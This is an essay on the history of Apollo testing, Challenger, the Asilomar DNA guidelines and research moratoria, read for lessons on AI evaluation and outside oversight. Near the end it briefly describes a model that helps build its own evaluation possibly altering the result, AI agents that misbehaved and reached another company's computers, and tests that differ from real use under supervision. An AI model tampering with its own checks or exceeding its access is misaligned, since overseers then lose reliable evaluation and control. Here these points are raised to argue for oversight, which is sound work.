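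George Mueller, who took charge of NASA's crewed spaceflight in September 1963, ordered all-up testing instead, which means flying the complete system on its first test. In a memo of 31 October, *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, Mueller (1963) told three NASA centres to put working stages and a complete spacecraft on the first Saturn V. He still asked planners to allow for "two successful flights" before a crew went up. The official timetable put the first crew on the seventh Saturn V, but his condition would allow one on the third.

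Von Braun's senior staff reacted with "shock and incredulity", one of them recalled in NASA's history *Stages to Saturn* (1980; 2023 edition). They had fired dozens of V-2 missiles before the design was ready, and had seen many early failures of its successors. They had learned to make only one major change between flights, so that they could trace a failure to its cause. The Saturn V's second stage worried them most, because it had a cluster of five engines burning liquid hydrogen, a difficult fuel. Walter Haeussermann asked how anyone could put a probability on the success of a stage that had never flown.

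Mueller had seen all-up testing in the air force's missile programmes, including Minuteman. Arthur Rudolph, who managed the Saturn V, thought those programmes were a poor precedent for it. Mueller answered "So what?" when Rudolph showed him models of the Saturn V and Minuteman, built to the same scale, and explained how much simpler the small solid-fuel missile was.

His main reasons were time and money. NASA had asked for $5.75 billion, but President Lyndon Johnson needed the vote of a senator who wanted its spending below $5 billion. Testing the rocket piece by piece could have taken four flights, a year of extra preparation and hundreds of millions of dollars. Eberhard Rees, von Braun's deputy, pointed out that workers would have had to reconfigure the launch site for every version, which made a landing before 1970 very doubtful.

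Testing the whole rocket at once also had a technical justification, because a successful flight by a partial rocket would have been limited evidence about the complete one. Water ballast takes up much less room than liquid hydrogen, so a rocket with ballast in place of its upper stages would have been shorter than the real one and would have behaved differently in the air. The engineers could have filled dummy stages with hydrogen to get the size right, but then they would have had little reason not to use working stages and burn it.

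Von Braun called this reasoning "impeccable", although his colleague Ernst Stuhlinger remembered Mueller winning them over with "a psychological argument" rather than a technical one (Los Angeles Times, 2015). Von Braun agreed to the plan within about a week and asked for a fallback. He exaggerated when he told Mueller that his team was solidly behind it.

### The odds of a clean first flight

Suppose each of the three stages has an independent 20 per cent chance of a defect that shows up on its first flight. An all-up flight, which tests all three at once, has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, chance of showing no defects. A flight with only the first stage live has an 80 per cent chance, but it tests just that stage.

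The rocket has 0.6 defects on average under either plan. If each defect spoils one flight and the engineers then repair it, the stage-by-stage plan takes three good flights and an average of 0.6 spoiled ones, or 3.6. The all-up plan takes one good flight and an average of 0.6 spoiled ones, or 1.6. All-up testing therefore takes two fewer flights on average, whatever the defect rate.

This calculation is weakest in assuming that engineers can repair a defect after one bad flight. They know where to look when a rocket with one new stage fails, but when an all-up rocket fails, any of its three stages may be responsible, and there is about a 21 per cent chance that at least two have defects. If the rocket explodes early, engineers learn nothing about the stages that never fired. Even so, in this example each defect would have to spoil more than four all-up flights before the slower plan used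 fewer rockets.

A count of flights leaves out the losses from a failed all-up test, which destroys three working stages and a spacecraft. For the first Saturn V, these cost an estimated $180 million. A public explosion might also have ended the programme before anyone could repair the fault. Mueller said later that "the whole Apollo program and my reputation would have gone down the drain", according to Missouri S&T's *George Mueller*. But a failure would not have been irreversible in the way that igniting the atmosphere would have been, because nobody would be on board and the rocket would fly out over the ocean.

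### Moving the small steps to the ground

Mueller's decision removed incremental steps from the flight programme, but engineers still tested in stages on the ground. Before launch, each first-stage engine ran for an average of 650 seconds in test firings, although it would burn for only about 150 seconds in flight. Marshall also built a stand where all five engines could fire together at full thrust. At the launch site, crews practised with a full-size test version of the rocket.

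These checks found many problems. In March 1967 a briefing on the first flight rocket listed 1,200, and work teams planned to clear 80 a day. In June, workers took the assembled rocket apart because inspectors had found about 80 flawed welds in a second stage built later, and similar flaws in this rocket's second stage. A practice countdown that should have taken one week took three.

The rocket flew on 9 November 1967 as Apollo 4, and all three stages worked. Von Braun told Rudolph afterwards that he had never thought such a flawless first flight possible. The success showed that the Saturn V could fly, but it is little evidence of whether testing all the stages together was wise, because with the odds in the example above, NASA would have had a clean flight about half the time.

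### The Apollo 1 fire

By then three astronauts had died in a test that nobody considered very dangerous. On 27 January 1967, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown on the launch pad, inside the spacecraft for the first crewed Apollo flight. Technicians had sealed the cabin and filled it with pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure. A fire broke out, and rescuers took five and a half minutes to open the hatches.

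*Chariots for Apollo* (Brooks, Grimwood and Swenson, 1979) reports that the review board never found what started the fire, but named six conditions that led to the disaster: the sealed oxygen cabin, large amounts of combustible material, vulnerable wiring, vulnerable coolant pipes, poor means of escape and poor provision for rescue. The board concluded that the Apollo team had concentrated on the hard problems of space travel and given too little attention to "mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety". Frank Borman, an astronaut on the board, said he would not have been afraid to enter the spacecraft that day. Apollo had many checks in 1967, but they covered only the hazards engineers had recognised, just as the Castle Bravo calculation covered only the reactions its designers thought important.

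NASA fitted a quick-opening hatch, removed combustible materials where it could, and used a mixture of nitrogen and oxygen in the cabin on the ground. Apollo 7, the first crewed Apollo flight, launched on 11 October 1968, about twenty months after the fire. Mueller put the delay to crewed flight at about 18 months and the direct cost at $410 million, according to American Spacecraft's *Tragedy and Recovery*. Development continued during the delay, and NASA flew three missions without crews, including Apollo 4.

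### The lettered missions

In September 1967 Owen Maynard of NASA's Houston centre proposed seven types of mission, lettered A to G, as steps towards a Moon landing. The command module would carry the crew there and back, and two of the crew would land in a separate craft, the lunar module.

| Letter | Planned test | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| A | Saturn V and high-speed return to Earth, no crew | Apollo 4 and Apollo 6 |
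| B | Lunar module, no crew | Apollo 5 |
| C | Command module and crew in low Earth orbit | Apollo 7 |
| C-prime (added in August 1968) | Command module and crew in lunar orbit | Apollo 8 |
| D | Both craft and crew in low Earth orbit | Apollo 9 |
| E | Both craft and crew in high Earth orbit | Never flown |
| F | Both craft and crew in lunar orbit | Apollo 10 |
| G | Landing | Apollo 11 |

The planners disagreed about how many steps they needed. Those in Houston wanted a flight to lunar orbit before the landing, to learn about navigation, communications and temperature control far from Earth. Mueller thought that flight would be as hazardous as landing and objected that "Apollo should not go to the moon to develop procedures," but the Houston planners largely prevailed.

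### The faults on Apollo 6

The second Saturn V flew without a crew on 4 April 1968 as Apollo 6. About two minutes into the flight, the whole rocket began to vibrate lengthwise. Later, two of the second stage's five engines shut down, and the third stage reached orbit but would not restart. Von Braun said that a crew would have come home safely, but that "with three engines out, we just cannot go to the Moon."

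His team had feared this kind of failure in 1963, with several faults in several stages at once, yet the engineers were able to tell the faults apart. Temperature sensors had recorded a flow of cold gas from the 70th second, which pointed to a leaking fuel line in one second-stage engine. When that engine failed, a signal meant to close one of its valves went to a healthy engine and shut that down too. The third stage's engine had the same weak fuel line.

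But at first the engineers could not make a line fail on the ground, even when they raised the pressure, flow and vibration beyond anything they expected in flight. Then they pumped liquid hydrogen through eight lines in a vacuum chamber, and all eight broke within 100 seconds. In the earlier tests, the cold line had liquefied the air around it, and the liquid had collected around a flexible section and damped its vibration. Above the atmosphere there was no air to do this. An evaluation of an AI model can mislead in a similar way if the test setting supplies something that ordinary use lacks, such as close supervision.

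The lengthwise vibration had a different cause. The first-stage engines pulsed about 5.5 times a second. During the flight, the rocket's own rate of vibration rose to 5.25 times a second, close enough for the engines to shake the whole vehicle. The fault depended on the complete rocket, so testing an engine on a stand could not have revealed it. This is a strong argument for testing whole systems early. The engineers fixed the problem by putting pockets of helium gas in the oxygen lines to absorb the pulses.

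They demonstrated both repairs in ground firings in August 1968. By then the Saturn V had made one good flight and one poor one, which fell short of Mueller's condition of two successful flights. Robert Gilruth, the head of the Houston centre, had argued in 1967 for a third flight without a crew, but NASA put astronauts on the third rocket.

### Sending Apollo 8 to the Moon early

The third Saturn V was supposed to carry the command module and the lunar module into Earth orbit, but the lunar module reached Florida that June with more than 100 deficiencies. George Low, who managed the spacecraft in Houston, proposed sending the command module to the Moon without it. At a meeting on 14 August, described in American Spacecraft's *Tastes of Triumph*, NASA's deputy head, Thomas Paine, questioned the plan. He reminded the managers that they had recently been unsure whether the rocket was safe for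 a crew, and now they wanted to send it to the Moon. All of them still supported the plan.

Von Braun said that once a crew was on board, it didn't matter how far they went. Going farther didn't make the launch more dangerous, but it made the rest of the flight riskier. Astronauts in Earth orbit could return quickly, while a crew at the Moon would be days from home and would depend on the spacecraft's main engine to leave lunar orbit. They would also have no lunar module, which served as a lifeboat for the crew of Apollo 13 in 1970.

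The proposal shocked James Webb, the head of NASA. He let preparations continue but did not commit to a lunar flight before Apollo 7 had flown. After that flight went well, William Bergen of North American, which built the command module, argued that repeating it would be "a risk with no gain". This is a sound objection to adding steps for their own sake, since every launch endangers a crew. But Walter Burke of McDonnell Douglas preferred an intermediate step, looping around the Moon and returning without entering orbit, because only one command module had flown with a crew. Paine approved the orbital flight in November, and it succeeded at Christmas.

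Mueller later said that Apollo 8 would not have flown if he had not been comfortable with it, according to Air & Space's *A&S Interview*. Low's plan changed the order of the steps, but Webb still required a good result from one flight before NASA committed to the next.

### The Soviet N1

The Soviet Union also flew its Moon rocket, the N1, complete from the first launch. Its first stage had thirty engines, which the builders never fired together on the ground. They had no test stand for the complete stage and lacked the time and money to build one. They tested sample engines from each batch, but the engines that flew had not run before launch.

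The Soviet N1 rocket flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972 and failed each time while its first stage was burning. In July 1969, less than three weeks before the Apollo 11 landing, one fell back and wrecked its launch pad. NASA reports, in a history written before the Soviet Union publicly acknowledged these failures, that another broke up in 1971 and that the last apparently failed in its first stage.

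With equally reliable engines, a rocket with thirty, like the N1, is more likely to have one fail than a rocket with five. If each engine has a 99 per cent chance of working, all five will work 95 per cent of the time, but all thirty only 74 per cent of the time. The N1 could fly with some engines off, so one failure would not necessarily destroy it. But an exploding engine could damage those around it, and the N1's designers could study all thirty running together only in flight.

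Since both countries used all-up testing, the method alone can't explain why the Saturn V worked and the N1 didn't. The lack of ground tests probably contributed, because all four N1 failures occurred in the first stage, which nobody had tested as a complete unit. The N1 programme also had less money and rival design bureaus, and its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, died in 1966. With so many differences between the programmes, we can't tell from comparing them how much a first-stage test would have helped.

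### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. NASA had already flown 24 shuttle missions safely, and had held formal reviews before the flights.

Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters came in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. The gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but engineers found eroded ones after several flights. They studied the damage and judged that enough of the seal remained, and the flights continued. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for gradually accepting a known warning sign because it has not yet led to disaster. In her account, managers mostly followed the rules, reporting the erosion and discussing it in their reviews, but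 each time they accepted a little more damage as normal. She didn't think they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying because cold weather would stiffen the rings. NASA managers challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it. Participants had compared temperatures mainly among the flights with damaged rings and saw no clear pattern. When the presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights, a link between cold and damage appeared. Hot gas had damaged rings on three of the twenty flights at about 19 degrees Celsius or warmer, but on all four flights at about 17 degrees or colder.

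The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one launch at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 274 years and expected to lose only one.

The 24 safe flights were too few to settle the disagreement. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79 per cent (0.99²⁴) if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, and almost 100 per cent if it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers claimed. The safe flights were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure, which was far too little evidence to justify their confidence. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68.

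Feynman also objected to NASA's claim of a "safety factor" of three. NASA had based it on the fact that gas had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail. But the design allowed for no erosion at all, so the damage meant that the engineers didn't understand the joint and couldn't assume that the erosion would stop at a third next time.

### The "Moonshot Safety" argument

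*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 essay also titled *Moonshot Safety*, uses this history to argue for strict gates in AI development. According to the essay, Apollo skipped no step, and NASA stopped after its fatal fire while the Soviets kept going after their failures. The essay credits the independent checks and pauses with getting Americans to the Moon. It argues that AI companies are repeating the pattern that led to Challenger, and that a company that builds proper gates will earn enough trust to deploy systems that no one else can.

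NASA skipped steps, contrary to the essay's claim that "no step was skipped". Mueller cut the flights that would have tested the Saturn V stage by stage, NASA never flew mission E, and Apollo 8 went to lunar orbit before any crew had flown the lunar module. The essay lists Apollo 7, 8, 9 and 10 as if NASA had always meant to fly them in that order. NASA also put a crew on the third Saturn V after a flawed second flight, and sent that crew to the Moon partly because the lunar module was late, although the essay claims that nobody redefined a milestone to suit the schedule.

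The Soviet Union also paused crewed flights. On 24 April 1967, three months after the Apollo fire, Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute of his spacecraft, Soyuz 1, failed. For the next eighteen months, the Soviet Union flew no crews and tested redesigned Soyuz craft without people on board. It resumed crewed flights with Soyuz 3 on 26 October 1968, four days after Apollo 7 returned. Both countries halted crewed flights for a similar length of time and continued flights without crews, so the pause can't explain why only one of them reached the Moon.

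The essay's claim that the Soviets cut corners is stronger. Soviet engineers put Komarov aboard a Soyuz before any test flight of the spacecraft had fully succeeded, and they later launched the N1 without testing its first stage as a whole. How much they learned before a flight is a more plausible explanation of the difference than whether they stopped after an accident.

The claim that safety work made the landing possible is also partly right. The redesigned spacecraft was much safer, and a fire on the way to the Moon would probably have killed the crew and might have ended the programme. But von Braun believed the landing could not have happened as early as 1969 without all-up testing. Apollo is therefore at least as good a precedent for combining large steps with thorough tests as for taking a fixed series of small steps.

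The essay overstates how independent Apollo's checks were. A U.S. Senate report notes that NASA's own Administrator established the board that investigated the fire. Six of the board's eight eventual members worked for NASA. After the fire, NASA hired Boeing as what American Spacecraft calls a "watch dog", although Boeing also built the Saturn V's first stage. The board still produced a harsh report, and congressional hearings put more of the story on the record.

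A better example of a useful check came before Apollo 8. The contractors were close to agreeing that the rocket was ready, but Dieter Grau, who ran quality control at Marshall, was uneasy. Von Braun gave him time for one more complete inspection, and his staff found many small faults. Grau worked for the organisation that was building the rocket, but his job was to find faults rather than to meet a launch date, and von Braun, his superior, listened to him.

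The comparison between AI companies and Challenger fits some of the essay's examples better than others. According to the essay, Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to help debug the software that would evaluate it, under time pressure, and described this as a risk it was monitoring. The essay calls this normalisation of deviance, but it also says that no rule on the matter existed anywhere in the industry. If so, there was no standard for Anthropic to drift away from. Vaughan's idea better fits the essay's complaint that Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, its next level of safeguards, before training models that needed the level below, and then failed to do so. It also better fits the dropping of earlier pledges to pause.

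According to the essay, each release without a catastrophe makes the next inadequate evaluation easier to accept. That would be a mistake because, by the same arithmetic as for the shuttle, even 24 safe releases would hardly distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a negligible one. But companies sometimes act on warning signs. OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September 2026 after its agents misbehaved again, although the damage was limited.

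The remaining case for independent gates rests partly on a difference between rockets and AI. A faulty fuel line can't alter the sensor that measures it, but a model that helps build its own evaluation could, in principle, change the result. The essay proposes that a separate team check any such work with another model or without AI, which makes sense even if Apollo never needed a similar precaution.

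All-up testing also requires a test site that can contain a failure, which AI developers can't take for granted. They usually have to test a model whole, because they can't train half of it and learn how the other half will behave. NASA could test a whole Saturn V at once because a failed rocket would fall into the sea, but when OpenAI tested a swarm of agents, the failure reached another company's computers.

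The history gives less support to the essay's proposal that outside evaluators should have at least sixty working days with each frontier model. After Apollo 6, the length of NASA's wait depended on when engineers could explain the faults and show that the repairs worked, which took about four months. A minimum period could still stop a company from rushing its evaluators, but the evaluators would also need the power to extend it when a result remained unexplained.

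The essay's proposal for an independent body with authority to halt progress would also have changed who had to approve Apollo's first crewed Saturn V flight. In 1963 Mueller asked for two successful flights before a crew went up. In 1968 he recommended a crew for the third Saturn V, after one good flight and one bad one. He had sound technical reasons and turned out to be right, but he had to persuade Paine, who was working to the same deadline. An independent body might well have agreed to the flight, but Mueller would have had to convince people who had nothing to lose if the landing came in 1970.

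## Research moratoria and graded containment

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off the riskiest genetic engineering experiments until someone had assessed the hazard or found a way to contain it. They could not calculate the danger, and they had no measurement like Fermi's neutron count to show how close it was.

To make the recombinant DNA that worried scientists, a researcher cuts an organism's DNA with enzymes that leave matching ends and joins a piece to a vector, which carries it into a bacterium. The vector is usually a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) or a virus that infects bacteria. The bacterium then copies the foreign DNA whenever it divides. Most experimenters used a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a species whose other strains live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria there.

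### The letter of 1974

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, gave up a plan to put DNA from a tumour virus into *E. coli*. Two years later, other scientists were asking for plasmids to do the same kind of experiment, and Berg was "really shocked", according to Time's *Doomsday*. By then he was chairing a National Academy of Sciences committee on the subject.

In its letter to *Science*, "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), the committee asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One type might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The committee asked only for caution with ordinary animal DNA, which can contain sequences resembling those of tumour viruses. It also wanted the National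 Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and proposed an international meeting for early 1975.

The signatories admitted that the risks were potential and had not been demonstrated, and that the halt would hinder some worthwhile experiments. But the halt was narrow, since most work with recombinant DNA could continue, and it had a condition for ending. *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a history by the National Library of Medicine, calls the moratorium "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so it is safer to say that no breach came to light.

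### The Asilomar conference

The meeting on recombinant DNA research was held at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Its 155 participants included 21 journalists. The organisers invited people who were doing or planning such research, or who knew about its hazards, and working groups drafted proposals beforehand. At the end of the third day the organisers wrote a provisional statement, which the participants debated section by section and voted on by a show of hands, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues describe in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. Almost everyone agreed that most of the research could go ahead if the containment for each experiment matched its estimated risk.

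A draft of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sorts experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk. Researchers could now join animal-virus DNA to plasmids under at least moderate containment, and could extend antibiotic resistance under moderate or high containment. They still could not use toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes, or grow very large cultures that could make harmful products. The participants wanted standards to be strictest at first and to change as estimates of the risk changed.

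NIH's advisory committee met immediately after the Asilomar conference and used its recommendations as interim rules while writing its own. Most critics of the committee's second draft thought it too lax, though others thought it too strict, and the committee eventually voted line by line among three versions. NIH released the guidelines on 23 June 1976, before it had completed an environmental review. In a draft of that review, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), NIH explained that it hadn't waited because dangerous organisms were more likely to escape while there were no rules. It also conceded that its confidence in the rules rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists".

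### Barriers around the bacterium and inside it

The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment, in levels P1 to P4, kept organisms in the laboratory.

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary laboratory, standard hygiene, work on open benches |
| P2 | Restricted access during experiments, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that produces a lot of spray |
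| P3 | Controlled entry, air flowing inwards, all open vessels handled in safety cabinets |
| P4 | Isolated building or zone with airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, work in sealed cabinets with gloves |

Biological containment, graded from EK1 to EK3, made it harder for an organism to survive or spread if it escaped. At EK1, researchers used the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, with vectors that rarely spread to other bacteria. At EK2, they used a deliberately weakened system, and laboratory tests had to show that no more than one in 100 million of the bacteria preserved a marker gene from the vector outside special laboratory conditions. An EK3 system was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates. Singer (1977) reported in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that nobody had yet submitted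 an EK3 system for approval.

The EK2 limit gave much better protection against a small accident than a large one. A spill of a thousand cells would leave a survivor carrying the foreign DNA at most about once in 100,000 spills. A ten-litre tank of dense culture holds about 10¹³ cells, and the same survival rate would leave 100,000 of them alive. This helps explain why the guidelines generally allowed no more than ten litres of any culture known to make a harmful product.

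To weaken bacteria, Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama bred strains that could not make diaminopimelic acid, an ingredient of their cell walls. He expected them to burst wherever they could not find it, but when his group fed them to rats, some survived passage through the gut because they made a protective slime. Without this test, he might have certified a barrier that didn't work. Curtiss then removed genes needed for the slime, and this time his group found no survivors.

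Suppose a researcher wanted to cut up all the DNA of a mouse, put the fragments into *E. coli*, and look for a particular gene. Because some fragments might contain a dormant virus, the Asilomar scheme assigned the experiment to a moderate-risk laboratory with the safest available bacterium and vector, and the 1976 guidelines required P3 and EK2. For human or monkey DNA, which is more likely to carry a virus dangerous to people, the guidelines required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. No EK3 system existed, so the only option was P4 with EK2. Once the researcher had isolated a clone and shown that it contained no harmful genes, she could move it to a P2 laboratory and an EK1 strain.

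The rules allowed the mouse experiment in June 1976, but she could not have started it then because NIH had not certified an EK2 system. By January 1977 NIH had approved one weakened virus and one of Curtiss's strains, χ1776, for use with either of two plasmids. Early in 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified to clone a rat insulin gene. The scientists destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, but the episode became public only later that year.

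### The evidence for relaxing the rules

Some reassuring evidence existed before the guidelines came into force. Stanley Falkow of the University of Washington reported that two plasmids that can make wild *E. coli* cause diarrhoea did not do so in K-12, even though they helped it colonise calves. NIH also expected most foreign genes to slow a bacterium's growth. In its example, a strain that makes up 90 per cent of a population but grows 10 per cent more slowly than its natural rival falls to one in a million after 207 generations, or little more than a week if the bacteria divide every hour. Antibiotic resistance was an exception, because it helps bacteria wherever people use the drug. This exception supported the 1974 committee's decision to defer those experiments.

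In June 1977 specialists in gut bacteria and infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA into E. coli K-12 would not make it cause an epidemic. In the same year biologists discovered that animal genes are usually split into pieces that bacteria cannot join correctly, so a bacterium was less likely than they had feared to make a working animal protein by accident.

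Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH then ran the sort of experiment the 1974 letter had asked people to defer. Their group put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into weakened *E. coli* under P4 conditions. Mice that swallowed the bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected. This was direct evidence about one of the original fears, but only for one virus and one species of bacterium.

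NIH held a public meeting on relaxing the guidelines in December 1977 (Carlson and Goldhaber, 1977, *Recombinant DNA*). The agency lowered many of the containment levels a year later, and by early 1980 most experiments with *E. coli* K-12 needed only P1 and EK1, the lowest levels of physical and biological containment. The historian Susan Wright objects that the Falmouth scientists had mainly considered epidemics, and that their finding was less informative about harm to laboratory workers. She also thinks commercial pressure and the wish to avoid legislation encouraged NIH to move quickly. Both influences were real, but no recombinant organism is known to have caused an outbreak in the decades since. In the early 1980s Bernard Talbot, an NIH official, still described the risks as hypothetical.

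The rules could be relaxed because researchers had studied the hazard, including in the guts of rats and mice, while containment was in place. Waiting alone would not have produced this evidence. The Asilomar statement had called for such studies, and had noted that molecular biologists did not usually do them and would need help from specialists in infection and ecology.

### A citizens' board in Cambridge

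NIH released its guidelines on the same day the Cambridge, Massachusetts, city council held its first hearing on a laboratory Harvard wanted to build for this research. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at P3 and P4, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

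The council also asked for a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. The city manager, James Sullivan, explained the choice of members in a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976). He decided against a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also decided against a board of scientists, because scientists were the ones disagreeing and few of them had an open mind.

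Sullivan chose residents instead. The members included a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, and Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor who became chairman. In a July opinion article, The Observer (2026) presents the board as a model for AI and writes that its members "were not specialists". Most were not, but one was a doctor certified in infectious diseases. The board combined lay judgement with some relevant knowledge, which is better than either alone.

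Sullivan asked the board only whether research at P3 might harm public health in the city. The board could hire consultants, request reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and MIT, see laboratory plans, and take questions from residents. It heard witnesses and staged a mock trial, with scientists arguing the two sides and the board as the jury.

In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research in P3 laboratories. The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the work, and the biochemist Matthew Meselson praised the board's efforts. When the council met in February, Mayor Alfred Vellucci proposed a complete ban. After it failed, he joined the other eight councillors in approving the board's recommendations, according to Dalton in *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

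The city's rules went beyond NIH's in other ways besides inspections. According to the National Library of Medicine, biohazard committees had to include laboratory technicians, and workers had to have safety training. P3 experiments had to use an EK2 system. The ordinance also applied to everyone in the city, regardless of who funded the work. Harvard's laboratory was ready for inspection by October 1978, just as NIH was preparing to relax its rules, and The Harvard Crimson (1978) questioned whether the university had wasted its time and money.

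### The pauses in virus research

The next well-known halt came after the experiments that prompted it. In 2011 groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. In January 2012 about forty flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a sixty-day pause in such experiments.

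The organisers ended the pause in January 2013, after a year, saying that governments had had time to review their rules. They added that scientists should not resume work where the rules were still unsettled, so researchers with US funding had to wait. The United States began to screen government-funded work on dangerous pathogens for possible misuse, and added a special review for proposals to make H5N1 more transmissible. Journals published both of the original papers in full in 2012, during the pause.

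The next halt followed laboratory accidents. In the summer of 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, and that one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS more transmissible or deadlier, and asked scientists already doing such work to pause voluntarily.

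The US pause on funding gain-of-function research ended in December 2017, after a long study of risks and benefits. Under a new policy, a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services would review the most dangerous proposals before the government funded them. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups were among the first to get approval. Only a handful of projects had to go through this review in its first years, and at first the department did not publish its reasoning, so outsiders could not tell whether the panel was rejecting bad experiments.

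On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that again suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", work that makes a pathogen more harmful in specified ways. The order also ended funding for such research in countries including China and Iran, and it allowed the government to bar offenders from federal life-science grants for up to five years. The suspension was to last until officials had written a new policy, which was due within 120 days, but they missed the deadline. When a halt lasts until a policy is written, researchers who have met every requirement may still wait indefinitely for officials to finish it.

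These episodes don't show that pausing reduced the chance of a pandemic, since nobody knows what would have escaped without the pauses. Governments can quickly withhold money from a laboratory, but the 2014 pause did not legally bind privately funded work, and the 2025 order only told officials to propose a way of dealing with it.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. Proteins are built from left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science that nobody should make one without strong evidence that it would be safe. They reasoned that immune systems might fail to recognise it and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable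 to attack it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants.

Some of the authors had been working towards mirror cells themselves. They thought a mirror cell was at least ten years away, so they could ask for restraint before anybody had a product to protect or a result to publish. Berg's committee, by contrast, had acted when other laboratories were already planning the experiments.

Graded containment is less reassuring for mirror bacteria than it was for the research discussed at Asilomar. The Asilomar scientists could study the risk with weakened bacteria, and natural competitors would probably have removed a few escaped cells. If the warning about mirror bacteria is right, releasing one could be irreversible, because competitors and immune defences would fail to stop it. The scientists who issued the warning considered building weaknesses into the organism, but thought that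 these might not be reliable enough against evolution or deliberate misuse.

Sceptics answer that the harm is still hypothetical and that a mirror bacterium might starve, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. Much of the argument since then has been over where research should stop. Mirror-image proteins and short strands of DNA are not alive and could make useful, long-lasting drugs. Supporters of restraint mostly agree that mirror cells should be forbidden, but they disagree about the mirror ribosome, a version of the machine a cell uses to make proteins. It would be useful for producing mirror-image proteins but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

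### Could AI developers do the same?

The case for an AI Asilomar begins with the companies' reluctance to slow down alone. In the radio report *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026), Nick Fountain of NPR's Planet Money calls this a collective action problem and says the biologists "solved a similar conundrum". If scientists racing for discoveries could agree to stop, AI companies might too.

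Biologists gain credit by publishing, so anyone who broke the 1974 moratorium would have had to reveal the violation to get credit for the work. An AI company can profit from a forbidden model without telling anyone that it exists, by using it to improve its products or to write code for the next model. Berg's committee did not need access to laboratories' internal work, but AI companies would need outsiders with such access to achieve the same result.

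#### The number of laboratories

The Observer article calls recombinant DNA "a contained problem in a handful of laboratories". This was roughly right in 1973, but the technique was already spreading when Berg's committee met, which was one reason for the letter. The equipment was cheap, and other groups were asking for the plasmids. Stanley Cohen of Stanford, who had developed a widely used plasmid, sent it to colleagues on condition that they did not use it for certain risky experiments, so the few suppliers had some control over how others used the technique.

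Frontier AI may be the easier case on this point, because only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and they depend on a small number of chip makers. But an agreement among these companies would not cover people who modify a model that is already available to download.

#### The commercial stake

In 1974 nobody was selling products made with recombinant DNA. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but "commercial rivals rarely hold back". The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* says that academic biologists worked in a culture of collaboration, while most AI developers work for private firms.

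Commercial interests were involved earlier than this contrast suggests. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, naming Cohen and another signatory of the letter, Herbert Boyer, as inventors. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976. Shortly after the guidelines came out, Stanford asked NIH to review its patent policy, which led to NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977).

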